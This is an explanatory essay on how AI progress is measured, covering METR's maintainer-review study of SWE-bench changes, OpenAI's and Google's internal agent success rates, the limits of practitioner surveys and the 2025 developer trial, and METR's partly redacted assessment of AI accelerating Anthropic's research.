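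Maintainers' fussiness about details doesn't seem to explain the gap. When METR counted a change as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the results were very similar. Overly strict tests could in principle narrow the gap by failing changes that maintainers would accept, and OpenAI found such tests in its audit of the same benchmark. METR checked AI changes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks and found a valid change for only one task, though the sample was small and not random.

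The study doesn't show that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally have, although METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the review easier for the agents.

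METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons:

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Horizons based on maintainers' judgments are shorter than those based on automatic scoring by a factor of two to about 20. METR is confident that automatic scoring greatly overstates the horizon on these tasks, but warns that the exact figures are unstable because SWE-bench gives human times only as broad ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and its tasks don't vary much in length.

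The maintainers' inconsistency may also make these horizons look too short. METR doesn't mention adjusting them for the 32% of human changes that the maintainers rejected. If it made no adjustment, a fairer horizon would be the task length at which maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, half the 68% they accept from humans. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier examples, that length is about twice the 50% horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would then have a horizon of about 17 minutes under human review, about a third of its 50 minutes on the tests.

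### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can also measure how agents do on their employees' actual work. In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for January to July on tasks that its research staff had given to coding agents. The staff chose which tasks to delegate, so these may be easier or harder than research work in general. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded at each task, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need.

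OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, which could bias the success rate. Suppose agents succeed at 40 tasks and fail at 40, while the outcome of another 20 is unclear. The reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

Over the previous six months, people had also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

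In its November update, OpenAI estimated that the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI had updated its method since its September post, so the figures from the two posts don't form a single series.

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those involving launching them. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, a Russian report on the update, adds that they succeeded at 72% of technical questions and 29% of tasks involving building environments for training and testing models. The rate was 25% for tasks involving code that runs finished models.

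With differences this large, the overall success rate can change even if the agents' abilities don't. If staff gave agents equal numbers of monitoring tasks and tasks that involve code for running models, the agents would succeed at 52% of them at the rates above. If the second kind grew to three-quarters of the total, the overall rate would fall to about 39%. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that staff may have changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved.

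Success is also hard to judge. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If the classifier misses such mistakes, OpenAI's success rates are too high, much as SWE-bench's were when judged by the maintainers' standard.

Google published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but it covers only one period, so it can't show growth. Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant overall acceleration of AI research and development. It says that some parts of the work are being automated but that people remain involved.

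### How large is the gap?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates from both companies' data that agents can complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% success. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. He found that the horizons forecasters project from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

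Multiplying back gives projected 80% horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's. These projections are converted from ECI scores, not measured on METR's tests, and the gap is smaller with a measured horizon. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes on METR's tasks, about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 21 times his figure for Google. This comparison mixes companies, and OpenAI's and Google's October models may well have had longer horizons than Mythos Preview, but it shows how much the gap depends on the projection.

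The human times may also refer to people who differ in how well they know the code. OpenAI's researchers know their code well, whereas METR times newcomers, who took five to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might therefore take a newcomer more than two and a half hours. Naam accepts that familiarity could make up to a tenfold difference, but points out that his gaps are much larger.

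The table shows how much of each gap would remain if people who know the code were 5, 10 or 18 times as fast as newcomers.

| Comparison | No adjustment | 5 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 18 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI projection and OpenAI's tasks | 33 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| ECI projection and Google's tasks | 41 | 8.2 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Mythos Preview on METR's tasks and OpenAI's tasks | 12 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
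| Mythos Preview on METR's tasks and Google's tasks | 21 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

A tenfold difference in familiarity would reduce the 33-fold gap to 3.3-fold. This would explain 3.3 of the gap's 5.0 doublings, or about two-thirds. The remaining 1.7 doublings amount to about six months of progress at the 3.6-month doubling time METR reported in November.

This adjustment is valid only if OpenAI's estimates of human time are for people who know the code. OpenAI describes them only as the time a human would take. If the classifier estimated times for a capable newcomer, they would already be comparable with METR's, and familiarity would explain none of the gap. One way to find out would be to time both OpenAI researchers and outside engineers on a random sample of the delegated tasks.

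How people delegate could also widen or narrow the gap between tests and real work. A researcher with a four-hour job might do the routine parts and give the agent only the 20 minutes that proved difficult. If the agent fails, this counts as a failure on a 20-minute task, even if agents can usually complete tasks of that length. Another researcher might keep the difficult part and delegate the rest, which would make the agent look better. People may also step in with a quick correction to save time, even when the agent would eventually have succeeded without help.

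Ambiguous requests can greatly reduce an 80% horizon. If 10% of requests are so unclear that no agent can satisfy them, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, this cuts its 80% horizon by more than half. Naam's adjustment for such requests is therefore reasonable, but the result depends on how common they are. But interpreting vague requests is part of many jobs, so an agent that can't do it really is less useful.

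Naam's evidence supports the view that agents can't reliably complete hours-long tasks at work, even though a projected 80% horizon seems to suggest they can. It doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong by a factor of 33, because much of that gap may come from the projection and from whose time the figures describe. The maintainer study is better evidence that tests overstate what agents can do, since it compares two judgments of the same work, but it covers only small code changes and older models.

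### Is real work also improving more slowly?

A constant gap wouldn't affect the doubling time, just as a timing error shared by all models wouldn't. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a tenfold gap would only mean that horizons on real work reached any given length about a year later than horizons on tests. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, based on the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October.

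OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. The calculation below treats the two groups of tasks as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the groups' time ranges on a logarithmic scale. It then draws a curve of the type METR uses through the two success rates for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
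| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same success rates imply fast growth in the 50% horizon and very slow growth in the 80% horizon. The agents improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the October curve and kept its 80% horizon low. The calculated 80% horizon for October happens to match Naam's figure, but results on tasks of two to eight hours are weak evidence about tasks of 16 minutes.

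If the slope had been 0.6 in both months, the rise in either success rate would imply that horizons at every success level doubled every 3.3 to 4 months, which is about the rate expected from benchmarks. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's internal version of ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. If the 80% horizon doubles with every five points, it has doubled about every 3.7 months.

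Slow growth at the 80% success level could still be real. Agents may be learning to do some long tasks while still failing at a share of short ones because the requests are unclear or the tools unreliable. Users would then see little improvement if they delegate work without checking it, but a lot if they review the results and keep the good ones. Naam's claim is therefore plausible for reliable work, but slow growth at 80% doesn't mean that agents have progressed slowly on real tasks in general.

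Changes in what people delegate make even the faster growth uncertain. If staff learned to recognize which tasks agents can do, the success rate would rise without any improvement in the models. If they instead delegated harder tasks of the same length, the success rate would understate the models' improvement. OpenAI could separate these effects by running each new model on a fixed set of old requests.

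METR's maintainer study doesn't settle whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' judgments is widening or staying the same either. Scores based on the maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than scores from the automatic tests, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the scores based on maintainers' decisions rose faster than the test scores.

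## How reliable are practitioners' impressions of progress?

People who work with AI are poor judges of how much faster it makes them, though they sometimes notice changes that tests miss. In the best test of such impressions, from 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had shortened their work by 20% when it had lengthened it by 19%. METR's later data suggest that newer tools do save time, but they don't suggest that people have become better at judging how much.

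### How surveys came to fill in for tests

As models approached the ceiling of METR's task suite, one forecaster worried in an online discussion that everyone would soon be "flying blind again". AI companies were running out of tests too. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card. This report on the model's abilities and risks may cover whether it could greatly speed up AI research. *wunan's shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a critic who said of one Anthropic card that all the tests for this ability were close to saturation, and that the staff who used the model most reported a median speed-up of two times and a mean of more than three.

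A mean that far above the median suggests that a few very high estimates raised it. If five people report speed-ups of 1.5, 2, 2, 2 and 8, the median is 2 and the mean is 3.1. Without the 8, the mean is 1.9.

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticized the survey's sample size, its framing and the granularity of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. Framing matters because a question like "How much faster does the model make you?" suggests that it does.

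METR still uses surveys, and between February and April 2026 it asked 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI. A sample that large reduces the influence of a few unusual answers, but it doesn't help if most respondents are wrong in the same direction.

### The 2025 trial

METR had found this kind of shared error in a randomized controlled trial in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on mature open-source projects that they had known for five years on average. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains the procedure. The developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large ones into pieces of an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take with their usual tools and without any AI, and a random draw then determined whether they could use AI on it. They recorded their screens and reported the time they spent.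 After each task with AI, they also estimated how much time it had saved.

Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the paper's summary of the results. This table applies the results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 minutes |
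| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The measured 19% slowdown compares how far tasks with and without AI overran the developers' forecasts. If a developer forecasts an hour for each of two tasks and the one without AI takes 66 minutes, a 19% slowdown means the one with AI takes about 79. The developers made their forecasts before they knew which tasks they could use AI on, so the comparison adjusts for difficulty without favoring either group.

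The developers expected to save 24% of their time and, after doing the work, still thought they had saved 20%, so the experience corrected only a small part of their error.

The trial wasn't blind, because the developers knew when they were using AI. It was also small, and its developers knew their projects very well, so they may have had less to gain from AI than newcomers. The slowdown finding is now out of date, because the developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and METR put the latter's 50% time horizon at only about an hour. Developers may still misjudge AI's effect on their speed when better tools no longer slow them down, since the error comes from people rather than tools, but one trial can't establish that.

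### Why METR couldn't simply repeat it

METR ran a follow-up with newer models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February concludes that these models speed developers up meaningfully, but that the trial's method no longer works.

One reason the study may understate the time AI saves is that some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed that work up and didn't want to risk doing it without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save 25% of the time overall. If the developer withholds three of the tasks AI would help with, the measured saving is only 14%.

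METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was larger than its data showed. This argument relies on the developers' own expectations, which the first trial had found to be badly wrong, but it only requires that developers have some ability to tell which tasks AI helps with most. They can have that ability even if they overestimate the benefit on every task.

The other reason is that many developers now run several agents at once. Without AI, a developer might need two hours for each of three tasks, or six hours in total. With three agents running at the same time, the developer might finish all three in three hours. Measured from start to finish, each task took three hours instead of two, so AI seems to have slowed the work by 50%, although the developer finished in half the time.

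Controlled experiments may still be possible, although Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, doubts that anyone can design an effective one now that everyone uses AI. People who refuse to work without AI might agree to use last year's model for some randomly chosen tasks, which would at least show how much the newer model adds. METR is also exploring automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts, the records of what the agents did. This analysis doesn't need a control group, but someone still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

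Bowley also points out that such studies cover single tasks done by independent open-source contributors, whereas most companies build software in teams that face organizational delays.

### Where the errors come from

The trial's summary doesn't explain why the developers misjudged their speed, but selective memory is a plausible cause. An agent finishing an hour's work in ten minutes is memorable, while spending 15 minutes correcting its mistakes feels like ordinary work. If AI saves 50 minutes on each of two tasks but adds 15 minutes to each of eight others, the user loses 20 minutes overall but may remember mainly the two successes.

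People also choose which tasks to give to AI, which can distort their impressions of how much it helps. If someone uses AI only for a quarter of their work and it halves the time that quarter takes, they can truthfully say it makes them twice as fast whenever they use it, but it saves only one-eighth of their total time. METR's trial removed this source of error from its measurement by randomly selecting the tasks on which developers could use AI, but the developers' everyday impressions still came from tasks they had chosen themselves.

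Even a correct impression of one step can mislead if that step is a small part of the project. If the step used to take a share f of the total time and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by:

**overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)**

The remaining work sets a limit, however fast the accelerated step becomes.

| Share of time the step used to take | Step 4 times as fast | Step 12 times as fast | Step 40 times as fast |
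|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.5 |

This conversion was at the center of a dispute over Anthropic's Mythos model. Staff reported being about four times as productive with it, and Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds that if staff really worked 40 times as fast, progress would much more than double. In the simplified table, Anthropic's view fits the middle row and Redwood's the bottom one. The answer therefore depends largely on how much time researchers spend on things AI can't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to run. Even in the middle row, though, a fourfold gain would make progress 1.6 times as fast.

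Asking more people helps average out individual mistakes, but not errors they share, which can come from reading the same enthusiastic accounts. The economists and machine learning experts who made forecasts for the 2025 trial did none of the coding, yet they expected even larger time savings than the developers did. A poll in a company chat channel may add to the shared error if people can see their colleagues' answers before giving their own.

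Commercial interest can push estimates either way. A company that sells coding tools benefits if people believe the tools save a lot of time. But an AI company may have reasons to report a smaller effect on its own research if a large one would oblige it to adopt stricter safety measures. Anthropic had both incentives in late 2026.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and METR published its report on November 5. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training efficiency and computing power, internal surveys, and counts of code written. It also conducted about 15 interviews. The report's main figures are based on very different kinds of evidence.

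| Claim | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index has risen faster since October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | Measured scores and a fitted trend |
| Its models are improving faster on well-specified tasks | About twice as fast (1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise METR) | METR's judgment |
| AI causes most of the speed-up | About 80% | METR's judgment |
| Staff are more productive with the best internal model | About 12 times | Informal polls and interviews |

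The last figure is the most striking and the least reliable. The Indian Express reports that it is an average, and about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and because one person's gain doesn't equal a speed-up of the whole company.

The 2025 trial can't be used to correct the figure, because nobody knows whether different people using far more capable models would make the same error. The developers' estimates in that trial were off by a factor of about 1.5 (119 minutes divided by 80), and dividing 12 by 1.5 still leaves an eightfold speed-up. The figure is also consistent with METR's estimate that progress had doubled. By the formula above, making one kind of work 12 times as fast would double the overall pace if that work used to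 take up about 55% of the time.

The 1.9 figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The system card for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

Luisa Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. Nearly every version gave a result of around two. These checks guard against an odd choice of method, but they can't correct for anything the benchmarks have in common, and the benchmarks all favor work that is easy to grade.

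Toby Ord instead questions how to interpret the trend. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such an increase usually produces a one-time jump. After allowing for that jump, he finds the trend is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In round numbers, suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 in the past year. If the larger training run accounted for five of those points, the underlying rise was 14.

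Ord's reading is a serious alternative, because the period of faster growth is short and one unusual model can change its slope a lot. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the index wasn't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. He may well be right, but readers can't check the redacted evidence.

The index also becomes less certain at high scores. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that most benchmarks were too easy for that model and that different reasonable selections of benchmarks could favor or disfavor it. *Over eight months of progress in two* converts the index scores into time horizons and calculates that the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview equals 2.86 doublings, which would raise a 12-hour horizon to 87 hours in two months. METR's direct measurement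 of an early version of Mythos Preview had an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That measurement was close to the ceiling, but the comparison is still a reason not to assume that a jump in the index reflects an equally large jump in what agents can do.

Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR says that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data and came away convinced of METR's result. His work is useful because he had expected to cast doubt on that result and didn't need Anthropic's private data.

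There is good evidence that Anthropic's scores began rising faster, but it is much less certain that they are rising exactly twice as fast. METR allows for anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

### Was AI the cause?

If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI adds only about a quarter of the old rate of progress if the true speed-up is 1.3, but 1.6 times the old rate if it is 3. These figures all assume the 80% share, which METR calls very uncertain.

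METR reached this conclusion partly by ruling out other explanations. It was confident that Anthropic hadn't started scaling up its training compute any faster. According to Rodriguez, METR thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. The timing also fits, because progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

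The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR also believes that other causes probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025. Progress might therefore have sped up then even without better coding agents. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview had instead credited the upward bend in the index to advances by human researchers. That doesn't contradict METR's estimate for October 2026, since METR thinks AI's contribution has grown, but it shows that informed people can explain the same curve differently.

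The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a rival explanation. According to Naam's summary, much of the acceleration appears to come from faster growth in spending and other inputs, although their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* relays a similar argument from skeptics who point out that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

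For example, suppose every doubling of research spending adds the same number of points to the index. If spending used to triple each year and now grows eightfold, it has gone from about 1.6 doublings a year to three. The index would then rise about 1.9 times as fast without any contribution from AI.

METR's finding about training compute rules out one version of this explanation, but staff, data and computing power for experiments are also inputs. A company's revenue roughly indicates how fast it can afford to expand them. Benjamin Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year over the longer term. If its research spending had grown just as steadily, that spending wouldn't explain a sudden change in the pace of progress. But AI companies also spend investors' money, so their budgets can grow faster than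 their revenue.

The two explanations also overlap. When Anthropic pays for more computing power so that its researchers can run more agents, it both increases an input and makes more use of AI. An economist might attribute the resulting progress to spending, while METR might attribute it to AI. Separating the two requires knowing what the same money would have achieved without the agents, and METR's public report doesn't contain that data.

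Even if METR is right about the cause, the acceleration might not sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) models the loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. The outcome depends on how large a further gain each gain produces. If each is half the size of the one before, an initial 10% improvement leads to another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total of about 20%. If each is larger than the one before, the gains keep growing. Wu's rough calculation suggests that the loop isn't yet strong enough for that, though it seems to be strengthening.

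### How much readers have to take on trust

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages and says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic also refused a small number of METR's requests for data. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much".

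Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may like to hear that its research is accelerating. But Anthropic had also promised to take additional safety measures once AI enabled it to make two years of progress in one. In August it put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from its private numbers. An estimate so close to 2, with such a wide interval, can't really show whether the company had reached that threshold.

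METR accepts no payment for these assessments, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who specialize in measuring the acceleration. They could explain the data better than anyone, but they may have influenced how METR interpreted it. Some of the skeptics have interests of their own too. Two of those mentioned in *Iron Makes Iron* work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its author works for OpenAI.

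### What experts notice before the tests do

Despite these problems, experts' impressions sometimes reflect a real change before a test can confirm it. On January 14, 2026, a forecaster who later joined METR predicted that the best 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours.

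Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster wrote that the prediction, barely a month old, already felt much too conservative, because one more doubling would bring the horizon to 24 hours and more than ten months of the year remained. The forecaster's new guess was over 100 hours.

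The forecaster knew how uncertain the 12-hour estimate was and didn't rely on it alone. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. Agents elsewhere had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Those projects had very precise specifications, so they don't show that agents have a time horizon of weeks or months, but they were reasonable grounds for revising the forecast.

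METR's later estimate that horizons double every 3.6 months supports the revision. At that pace, a 12-hour horizon in early February would grow to about 96 hours by the end of December. But TH1.1 was too close to its ceiling to confirm this.

Impressions also reveal changes in how people work. One Anthropic researcher told METR that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". A test that gives an agent one task with one correct solution can't measure the value of trying ten ideas that nobody would otherwise have had time for. As another example, Rodriguez notes that AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, even though, according to METR, its scores on mathematics tests haven't started rising much faster.

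Experts can be too cautious as well as too enthusiastic. The forecasters for the 2025 trial expected AI to help, but it didn't. In 2026, Ryan Greenblatt expected it to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, and said after METR's report that he had been seriously wrong. Many others changed their minds at the same time, but they were responding to the same partly redacted report, so their agreement adds little to the evidence in it.

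### How to make judgments more reliable

Writing forecasts down in advance is the easiest improvement. The January prediction was useful even though the forecaster soon abandoned it, because it gave a number, a date and a range. A series of misses in the same direction would show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, but one miss doesn't, since 40% of outcomes should fall outside a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile. The same forecaster gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. A single forecast like that is almost impossible to judge, because it takes dozens to see whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

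Blind comparisons can reduce the effect of expectations. A company could give its staff the old or the new model at random, without saying which, and ask them to rate the results. Random guesses would favor the new model in 15 or more of 20 comparisons only about 2% of the time, so such a result is unlikely to be luck. People may still recognize a model by its speed or style, so having them rate finished work is safer, as the maintainers did in METR's code review study.

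Logging tasks as people hand them over addresses selective memory. The log has to include abandoned attempts and an estimate, made before the result is known, of how long each task would take without AI. OpenAI's records of delegated research tasks come close to this. A log still covers only the work that people chose to delegate, so someone also has to record the work people did themselves and how long the whole project took. Wu gives a wish list of quantities that AI companies could measure and feasibly publish.

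The people who interpret the results should also lose nothing if a model is better or worse than its developer claims, and they shouldn't need the developer's goodwill to get access again. If Anthropic can't publish the evidence it redacted, it could let a second group examine it in confidence and report whether it reaches the same figures as METR. If both groups recorded their estimates before comparing them, readers could see how much the 80% depends on who made the judgment.
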